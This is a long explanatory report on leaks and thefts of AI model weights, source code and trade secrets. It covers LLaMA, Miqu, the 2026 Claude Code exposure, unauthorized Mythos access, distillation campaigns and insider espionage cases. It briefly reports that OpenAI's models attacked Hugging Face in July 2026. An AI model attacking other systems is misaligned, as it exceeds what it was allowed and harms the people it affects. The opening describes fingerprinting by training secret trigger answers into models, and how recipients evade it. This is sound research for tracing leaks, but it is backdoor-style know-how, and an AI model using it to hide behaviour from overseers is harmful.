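The owner can make such a mark by training the model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Germany's official language as "Deutsch" instead of "German". One matching answer proves little, but a hundred would be hard to explain by chance. The owner only needs to question the suspect model, so the method works even if a stolen copy is available only through a website.

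To trace a leak, the owner puts a different set of secret questions into each recipient's copy. Recipients can try to avoid being traced by comparing their copies and suppressing any answer on which they disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each question to a random selection of copies, so that some questions will appear in the copies of all the recipients working together. The owner asks the suspect model every question and, for each expected answer it gives, adds a point to every copy that contains that question. The copy with the most points is the likely source. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three recipients working together, this method almost always identified at least one of the three, provided that each copy contained about 500 questions.

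It is less clear whether such marks survive the changes people make to leaked models. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that memorized answers often disappear when somebody quantizes a model or trains it further. Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 questions with secret answers into a model with 8 billion weights, then trained it on the data behind Alpaca. More than 60 percent of the answers survived, which would still leave the owner with thousands. Gloaguen and colleagues prefer to spread a faint statistical pattern through everything the model writes in response to a broad kind of request, such as anything in French, because a thief would find that harder to filter out.

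Mistral's watermark did not stop the employee from posting the model or others from using it. It may have helped Mistral work out within about three days which customer was responsible. But with only a few customers, the company could have found out without the watermark, by recognizing its own model and calling them. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee.

A watermark can prevent a leak only if the recipient knows about it and has something to lose. Meta's personal download links could have deterred leaks in a similar way, but they were easier to defeat because the leaker could have left the link out of the torrent.

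### Leaks just before a planned release

At least two other models leaked shortly before their owners planned to publish them. In June 2023 Stability AI offered researchers the weights of its image generator SDXL 0.9 and said that a full open release would follow in mid-July. According to Civitai (2023), a website for sharing image models, some testers and hobbyists already had copies, and the model soon appeared on torrent sites. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove leaked copies, and in *Legal issue(s)* a Hugging Face staff member, multimodalart, told at least one user to delete the files. By 9 July Stability was letting anyone download the model, with some restrictions. It released the finished version, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July.

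A copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 4chan about a day before the model's official release on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put the download at almost 820 gigabytes and said it had leaked by accident from a page on Hugging Face. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* said the page's owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. If that is right, the leak was an accidental exposure and should not count as a theft.

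| Model | Who had copies | How it got out | How long before the planned open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Up to 4,000 researchers | Torrent on 4chan | None announced |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Researchers, testers and hobbyists | Torrent sites | A few weeks at most |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few customers | Hugging Face and 4chan | None announced |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Unclear | A Hugging Face page, then 4chan | About a day |

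Llama 3.1 405B was a stronger model for its time than Miqu. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the release. But the leak made it public only one day early, and few people could have downloaded it and found enough hardware to run it in that time. Leaks like this are also weak evidence of how recipients treat a model that the owner means to keep private, because someone who posts a file that will soon be free does little damage and probably expects little punishment.

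### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose that a company gives a model to n recipients, and that each of them has the same probability r of leaking it, whatever the others do. By the same reasoning as for repeated thefts of one model, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1 percent, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 63 percent with 100. With 4,000 recipients, a leak is practically certain. Even if each recipient of LLaMA had only a 1 in 5,800 chance of leaking it, Meta would have faced roughly even odds of a leak. So the leak could have happened even if nearly all of the recipients were trustworthy.

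It is hard to decide who counts as a recipient. Mistral gave Miqu to companies, but an employee of one of them leaked it. If 10 customers each let 20 people handle the files, and each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak is 87 percent. If the company counts only its 10 customers, at 1 percent each, it will estimate the risk at 10 percent.

Real recipients don't act independently, either, because they all have the same model, and some models are much more tempting to leak than others. Suppose a company gives a model to 100 recipients without knowing how tempting it will be. There is an even chance that nobody will leak it, and an even chance that each recipient will leak it with a probability of 2 percent. The average probability per recipient is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 63 to about 43 percent, because the risk is concentrated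 in half of the cases.

Other factors that the formula leaves out add to the risk. A company usually gives access first to the people it trusts most, so r tends to rise as the list grows. A technical weakness can also affect everyone at once, for example if all the recipients store their copies with the same badly secured hosting firm. The value of r also depends on how long recipients keep the files, since someone who keeps them for three years has more opportunities to leak or lose them than someone who deletes them after a month.

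Nobody can work out r from LLaMA and Miqu alone, because companies rarely publish how many outsiders have received their private models. We also can't conclude from these two cases that recipients who break the rules usually publish the model, because if one of Meta's researchers had quietly passed LLaMA to a friend's company, it would probably never have made the news.

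## The Claude Code and Claude Mythos incidents of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had two incidents that newspapers called leaks. In March, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In April, Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Neither incident is known to have leaked any model weights, whereas LLaMA and Miqu leaked as complete models.

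### A debugging file in a public package

Customers install Claude Code on their own computers, but the Claude model it uses stays on remote servers. When someone asks for a change to a program, Claude Code sends the request to the model, which replies with steps such as opening a file or running a test. Claude Code carries out these steps and sends back the results. Programmers call this kind of software a harness. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that at least some of the product's ability comes from the harness and not from the model.

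Anthropic distributed the tool through npm, a public website where developers download packages of JavaScript code. Before a company publishes a package, a build program usually compresses the code by deleting the programmers' comments and shortening variable names, which makes it very hard for people to read. The build program can also produce a source map, a file that links each part of the compressed code to the original so that the company's programmers can trace errors.

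Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, online by the early morning of 31 March, included its source map. The map pointed to an archive of the complete source code that anyone could download from Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The build program Anthropic used makes source maps by default. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and posted a link to the code on X at 4:23 a.m. New York time, VentureBeat reported.

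Anthropic said that somebody had made a mistake packaging the release and that nobody had broken in. The exposure was accidental, like Electronic Arts' demo disc, so it isn't counted as a theft. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025, and InfoQ mentions reports that the 2026 exposure was the third of its kind.

### What the code contained

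The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. InfoQ's summary lists roughly 40 tools the model can use, each with its own permission rules, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages the exchange with the model. Other parts coordinate several AI agents working at once, or store information the program keeps between sessions.

The code also revealed some of Anthropic's plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that it contained dozens of features that seemed finished but weren't yet available to customers, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. InfoQ found internal names for Claude models, an electronic pet, and a mode meant to stop Claude Code from mentioning company secrets when it contributes to public projects.

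People disagreed about how much harm this did. A commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that anyone who wanted the code already had it, since every customer had the compressed version. Outside developers had reverse-engineered that version before, and Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice. But the readable source is much quicker to learn from. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan that it could help skilled attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around the safeguards. According to Axios, competitors would gain most.

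None of the files contained model weights. Someone with the whole archive could study the harness, change it or connect it to another company's model, but would still need Anthropic's permission to use Claude. Anthropic could also change the harness in the next version, as F5 did with its products, though competitors would still know its plans.

### Copies, rewrites and takedown requests

Copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but users had already made more than 40,000 forks, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A fork is a user's own copy of a project that stays linked to the original.

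Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright notice against one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled the whole network of linked copies, more than 8,100 repositories, because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had stated that most of them infringed its copyright as much as the original did (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Some of the disabled repositories belonged to developers who had never shared the leaked code.

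After these developers complained, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removal to the repository and the 96 forks in its notice, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Those make up about 1 percent of what GitHub had disabled. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the wider removal was "not intentional". The figure of 8,000 removed copies, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* took from the Wall Street Journal, therefore overstates how many copies of the leaked code Anthropic had removed. It is also hard to reconcile with the 40,000 forks, unless the 40,000 include forks of other copies or of rewritten versions.

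The rewrites were a newer problem. The Decoder reports that one programmer used AI tools to translate the code into other programming languages, and that this version stayed online. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post on wshoffner.dev, credits a rewrite to Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer. According to the same post, other people stored the original code on decentralized services that don't respond to takedown notices.

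Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so a company has a weaker case against a rewrite than against an exact copy. Rewriting half a million lines by hand would have taken a team months or years, and few people would have bothered for a tool that changes every week. With AI, one person can start a rewrite before the company's lawyers have sent their first takedown notice. Takedown requests had already failed to remove the Grand Theft Auto VI files and NovelAI's model from the internet, and they are likely to become even less useful for source code.

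### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave early access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these companies to strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws.

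On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos without permission since the day it was announced. The Next Web reported that the members met in a private Discord channel, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group used Mythos through a vendor's computer systems.

The group could send Mythos requests and read its answers, much as an approved customer could. It showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Nobody outside the group has been able to check what it used the model for. Tom's Hardware reported that the group may also have had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

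Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The company doesn't appear to have published more detailed findings since, so outsiders don't know when it closed the access, how many people used the model, or what they asked it.

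The Mythos incident was a case of unauthorized access, like those at Okta and Uber, rather than a leak like Miqu. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, and its actions didn't let anyone outside the group use the model. Fortune nevertheless wrote in its headline that the group had "leaked" Mythos.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Meta had the same problem with LLaMA. The 40 companies also did not include contractors, such as the one whose employee reportedly let the group in.

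Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. That may be true, but he offered no evidence, and the Discord group had help from an insider. Even if China did have access, it wouldn't necessarily have the weights.

### Why the owner can withdraw access but not a download

When someone uses a hosted model, each request goes to a computer that the owner or its partner controls. That computer checks whether the account has permission, runs the model and sends back an answer. If the owner cancels the account, the next request fails the permission check. The owner can also switch the model off altogether.

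Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without contacting the owner, who therefore has no account to cancel. The owner could supply a program that won't run the model without authorization, but a thief can write or borrow another program, as LLaMA users did within days.

| | Source code of the tool | Access to a hosted model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider run the model with it? | No | Yes, until the owner closes the account | Yes |
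| Can the outsider alter the model? | No | Only in ways the owner offers | Yes |
| Can the owner see what the outsider does? | No | Yes, if it keeps records and checks them | No |
| What can the owner do afterwards? | Change the product | End the access | Train a better model |

An intruder is also more likely to lose access as more people share it. If the Discord group had publicly posted how it got in, thousands of strangers would have used the same method, and Anthropic would have had a much better chance of noticing. Someone who posts model weights doesn't face that problem, because each new download makes the model harder to remove.

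However, the owner can't withdraw access until they notice the intruder, and the Discord group seems to have used Mythos for at least several days before Bloomberg's report. Withdrawing access also doesn't erase what the intruder has already learned from the model. Mozilla's 271 flaws suggest how much a malicious user might have found in a short time, and that user could still exploit flaws in other people's software after losing access to the model.

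A model's answers can also be used to train another model, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies had collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from models including Claude and GPT since at least late 2024, according to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

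The owner of a hosted model can still act against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence in October that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. That range is wider than it looks, because a distiller who used to collect 1,000 answers would now get 100 at one end and 10 at the other. The defences don't affect answers that distillers had already collected.

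### The record at the leading laboratories

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case since Miqu of anyone stealing or publishing model weights that a leading laboratory meant to keep private. Employees have taken other AI secrets, and outsiders have got into laboratories' systems several times.

The most recent break-in at Anthropic came in October, under a programme in which the company invites people to look for weaknesses. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached some of those systems.

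Cathedral's researchers saw meeting notes, salaries and staff conversations about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's. Anthropic said the researchers had not touched the code of its AI systems or any weights, and had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before getting in through another company's business software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have done better.

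*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. No weights are known to have become public through that incident either.

The lack of a known public leak is fairly strong evidence that none has happened. Hobbyists constantly search for new models, and they took only days to suspect that Miqu was Mistral's. A working copy of Claude or GPT on a torrent site would attract far more attention than Miqu did. It could go unnoticed for a while under another name, but it would be unlikely to stay unnoticed for years, because people would compare its answers with the original's.

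The lack of a known private theft is much weaker evidence. Symantec and F5 were both slow to discover that someone had their source code, and a spy agency with a copy of a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret.

The distillation campaigns offer a small clue about whether a model has been stolen. The six Chinese companies probably didn't have the weights of Claude or GPT during the campaigns, since a company with the weights would have little need to collect the model's answers by the million. A government could still have stolen a model and kept it from its own country's companies, if only because a product that behaved exactly like Claude would reveal the theft.

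## Trade secrets taken by insiders for a rival or a state

Employees can steal their company's secrets without breaking in, because their jobs give them access. Most of those charged seem to have wanted the material for a new employer or their own business, and hardly any of it has become public. Much of it was design documents, not source code or model weights, so these cases are better evidence about thieves' motives than about stolen code in particular.

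### What Linwei Ding copied

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Google monitored files leaving its network, so Ding pasted the files' contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

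The indictment divides the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit, Google's AI chip, and the machines and software that join thousands of these chips into a supercomputer. The other four cover Google's systems built on graphics processors and a special network card. The trade secrets are specifications and design documents and include no model weights, so nobody could have used them to run Google's Gemini. But a company with enough engineers and money could have used them to build better machines for training its own models.

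Published figures for the size of the theft vary because they count different things. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported that prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents, with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors described only 105 of the documents, or 8 percent, as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* are presumably the pages of those 105 documents.

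In June 2022, less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young AI company in China, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and a MiraclePlus affiliate agreed to invest in return for 7 percent of the company. That November, Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

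### How Google found out

Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded another batch of files on 2 December 2023, this time from China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December.

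Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network activity records and found the year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had recorded Ding's activity all along but checked the records only after he drew attention to himself. If he had skipped the last batch of files and pitched to investors more discreetly, he might have left with the rest without anyone outside Google learning of the theft.

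None of the stolen documents are known to have become public, and the indictment doesn't accuse Ding of publishing or selling them. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the files or passed them to anyone. Prosecutors argued that the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology, which is unusually blatant for such cases. But Ding was advertising his company's capabilities, which he could do without showing anyone the files. The theft counts as private use, even if Ding had not yet used the documents.

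### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

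Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had said that Ding's dealings with state bodies in autumn 2023 revealed little about what Ding intended when he uploaded the files months earlier. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* added that a Chinese company is not the Chinese state. The judge also thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

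Ding's seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, MLex reported in October in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

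That month the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers those who take part in or benefit from a major theft of trade secrets. An investor can benefit from a theft without seeing the stolen files, so the sanctions are weak evidence that the documents reached MiraclePlus. Based on what the court accepted, Ding stole for his own business, so the case belongs with thefts for a rival rather than state espionage.

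### Levandowski, Li and the chip industry

Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer in Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo. As he prepared to leave in 2016, he downloaded thousands of the project's files to his own laptop. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 charges and admitted taking an internal progress report to benefit himself and Uber, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The judge who sentenced him in August 2020 called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

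Waymo grew suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board, which looked much like Waymo's own. Waymo sued, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million, but said it did not believe it had received Waymo's secrets. Nobody has reported a public copy of Levandowski's files. If Uber did get any of them, it had a strong reason to keep them from other companies building self-driving cars.

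The case of Xuechen Li is closer to the theft of an AI model, but most of what is known about it comes from his former employer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. xAI sued Li in August 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of fraud, misusing trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreements and violating California's computer access law. The company alleges that he took secrets about its chatbot Grok to bring to OpenAI, and resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

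xAI then sued OpenAI as well and lost. In February 2026 the judge found that it had not alleged any facts showing that OpenAI induced the thefts or that former xAI employees used stolen secrets there, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI tried again in March with an amended complaint. The judge dismissed that too, since asking a candidate such as Li about past projects is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. heise online's *AI secrets* adds that xAI may not refile, and that the court did not need to decide whether the accusations were true. The suit against Li is separate. If xAI's account is right, Li's copy was meant for one competitor, and no public copy has appeared.

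Insiders have also been accused of taking chip makers' secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips, over secrets from its newest production process. They alleged that one of the three, who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, got the information from former colleagues to help his new employer win more of TSMC's orders. Tokyo Electron dismissed him and said it had found no sign that the information had gone to anyone else. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served after pleading guilty to conspiring to steal chip designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

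Some stolen secrets interest governments more than companies. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company that developed technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that he was sentenced to 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's sentence. Nobody has reported a public copy of these files either. A government that obtained such designs would probably keep them secret, as the hackers who breached F5 did with what they stole.

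### Who takes trade secrets, and where they go

Two large studies of American lawsuits confirm that owners mostly sue people they know. David Almeling and colleagues examined 394 federal cases decided between 1950 and 2008. In more than 85 percent, the alleged thief was an employee or a business partner. Employees alone were the alleged thieves in 59 percent of the 2008 cases. In a companion study of 358 decisions by state appeal courts from 1995 to 2009, the combined share was above 90 percent.

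Neither study gives the share of stolen secrets that became public, because the researchers recorded who was accused and how the case ended, but not where the secret went. The figures also come from lawsuits, and many of the defendants had done nothing wrong. But the typical defendant is an employee who left for a competitor, which fits the individual cases above.

In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center published a study of 48 American cases in which insiders had stolen intellectual property. They described two common patterns. In one, an employee takes material that he has worked on and feels entitled to, often shortly before leaving. In the other, an ambitious employee recruits colleagues to collect material he can't access himself, usually to start a business or supply a foreign organization. The TSMC allegations resemble the second pattern.

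The centre's researchers concluded that very few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it. Most wanted an advantage in a new job, in a business of their own, or for a foreign government or company, none of which required making the material public. However, the centre classes employees who set out to harm their company separately, as saboteurs, so somebody who published secrets in anger might not appear among the 48. We therefore can't tell from its findings how rare such people are.

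### Why most insiders keep the secret

A trade secret is worth money to the person who takes it only while others don't have it. Suppose a set of designs would save a start-up $20 million in engineering. If no other newcomer has the designs, the start-up can charge less than its competitors or offer investors something they can't get elsewhere. Once the designs are on the internet, every competitor can save the same amount, and the thief has taken a serious legal risk for no advantage. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system, a claim he could hardly have made if anyone could download the plans. The same reasoning applies to Peter Williams, who sold exploits instead of using them himself.

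An insider is also easier to trace than an anonymous hacker. The employer knows who had access, and if the files are published, it knows exactly which ones to look for in its records. Google only needed a reason to search. An employer has no such reason when an employee shares the files with one trusted colleague, at least until someone reveals it.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had guarded its secrets badly, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. If that is right, and each of them independently had a 1 in 50,000 chance of publishing the documents, the formula used earlier for people with early access to a model gives a 96 percent chance that somebody would have done so. Since there is no public copy, the real chance per person was probably lower. This may be largely because few of those people would ever have opened the documents and hardly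 anyone outside the industry wanted to read them. A chatbot's weights would be more tempting to publish, as LLaMA's were.

There is one commercial reason to publish a competitor's secrets. A company that is far behind could take away the leader's advantage by giving the technology to everybody. But it would have to do so anonymously, and it would help its other competitors as much as itself. None of the cases here looks like such an attempt.

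### Insiders who publish

Some insiders leak code for reasons other than money. On 25 January 2023, somebody on a hacking forum posted a 44.7-gigabyte torrent of source code from Yandex, the Russian company that runs the country's main search engine. The code covered most of Yandex's big services, including search, maps, taxis and email. Yandex confirmed that it came from an internal repository but denied that the company had been hacked. Grigory Bakunov, a former senior manager at Yandex, said that an employee had leaked the code for political reasons and had not tried to sell it to competitors. The files were dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

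The poster claimed to have taken the files in July 2022, about six months before releasing them. People who help websites rank higher in search results were among the keenest readers, because the code listed more than 1,900 factors that Yandex had used to rank results. The torrent contained few trained models, so outsiders could study how Yandex's AI services worked but could not simply run them.

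Two months later Twitter discovered parts of its source code on GitHub, where they had apparently been public for several months. The account that posted them was called FreeSpeechEnthusiast, probably a jab at Elon Musk, who had bought the company in October 2022 and describes himself as a free speech absolutist. Twitter's managers suspected one of the thousands of people who had left that year. GitHub removed the code at Twitter's request, and Twitter asked a court to make GitHub reveal who had posted and downloaded the files.

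The evidence about motive is thin in both cases, since neither leaker has come forward. But publishing gave them an audience, which an employee needs if he wants to embarrass a company or protest against a government. Keeping the material exclusive would not help him. The employees who leaked Apple's iBoot and Mistral's Miqu don't seem to have wanted money either.

| Insider | What they took | Who stood to gain | Public copy | Legal position |
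|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs for AI supercomputers | His own start-up | None known | Convicted of theft, appealing |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Self-driving car files | Himself and Uber | None known | Pleaded guilty, later pardoned |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | Secrets about Grok | OpenAI, by xAI's account | None known | Sued by xAI |
| Former TSMC employees (alleged) | Details of a chip-making process | Tokyo Electron | None known | Charged in 2025 |
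| Chenguang Gong, research company | Missile-detection technology | Unclear | None known | Sentenced to 46 months |
| Yandex employee (reported) | Source code of most services | Nobody, commercially | 44.7 GB torrent | Never publicly named |
| Twitter employee (suspected) | Parts of the source code | Nobody, commercially | On GitHub for months | Never publicly named |

As the last two columns show, the five thefts with a named suspect have left no known public copy, and neither of the two public leaks has a named suspect. This is because most of the cases with a named suspect come from court cases, while the public leaks come from news about the leaks.

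### What court records leave out

Court records contain only thefts that somebody detected and thought worth pursuing, so they omit thieves who made too few mistakes to be caught. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because a lawsuit costs money and reveals to customers that its security failed. Prosecutors also choose their cases, and they give more attention to AI secrets with a possible link to China than to a departing salesman's customer list. These gaps all hide thefts that stayed private, so more insiders must have kept what they took than court records show.

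Trade secret lawsuits can also miss public leaks, because an owner needs a defendant and anonymous leakers are hard to find. Twitter, for example, went to GitHub before it knew whom to sue. Publication also generally ends trade secret protection. The owner can still seek damages from the leaker, but companies often use copyright law instead, as Anlatan did after the NovelAI theft.

The two gaps probably differ greatly in size. Collections of convictions don't include the Yandex and Twitter leaks, but journalists reported both within days of their discovery. If Ding had been more careful, neither the courts nor the press would have recorded his theft.

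## Stolen state hacking tools

Thieves have taken some of the software that spy agencies and their contractors write for breaking into computers. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a large collection of tools attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two Chinese groups had copied related tools before then, one as early as 2014. Outsiders discovered this only later, by comparing the Chinese versions with the published ones.

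### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced online that they had tools belonging to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a highly skilled team of hackers widely thought to be part of the NSA. The Shadow Brokers posted a free archive to prove that the material was genuine, and an encrypted one whose password they put up for auction.

Some people doubted the claim at first, but The Intercept soon found supporting evidence. One of the free tools contained the same tracking code as a secret NSA manual that the former contractor Edward Snowden had given to reporters.

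The auction's terms were strange, and the Shadow Brokers may never have expected to be paid. Bidders had to pay in advance, losers would not get their bitcoins back, and there was no closing date. The group also promised to publish everything if the bids reached a million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million. By October it had collected fewer than two bitcoins. It then asked the public to contribute a combined 10,000, and later offered the tools one at a time, without much more success.

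On 31 October 2016 they published a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly hacked. On 8 April 2017 they gave away the archive they had tried to sell by posting its password, with a message that partly protested President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield. Six days later they released a set of tools for attacking Windows computers, including one called EternalBlue.

Microsoft had fixed several of the flaws on 14 March, probably because the NSA had warned it, but many people had not installed the update. Within two weeks of the tools' release, attackers had used them to infect more than 200,000 computers. WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread around the world on 12 May and disrupted hospitals in Britain. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools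 before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

EternalBlue was a finished exploit, so anyone who downloaded it could use it without first finding a flaw. WannaCry appeared exactly four weeks after EternalBlue's release. The Windows source code leaks of 2004 and 2020 led to no known attacks on that scale.

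Nobody has publicly established who took the tools or when. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, which suggests a delay of up to three years before publication. Investigators suspected Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded about 50 terabytes of NSA data at home. He was sentenced to nine years in 2019 for keeping the data, but nobody has shown that the Shadow Brokers got their files from him, and the group kept posting while he was in custody.

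### The copies that Chinese groups already had

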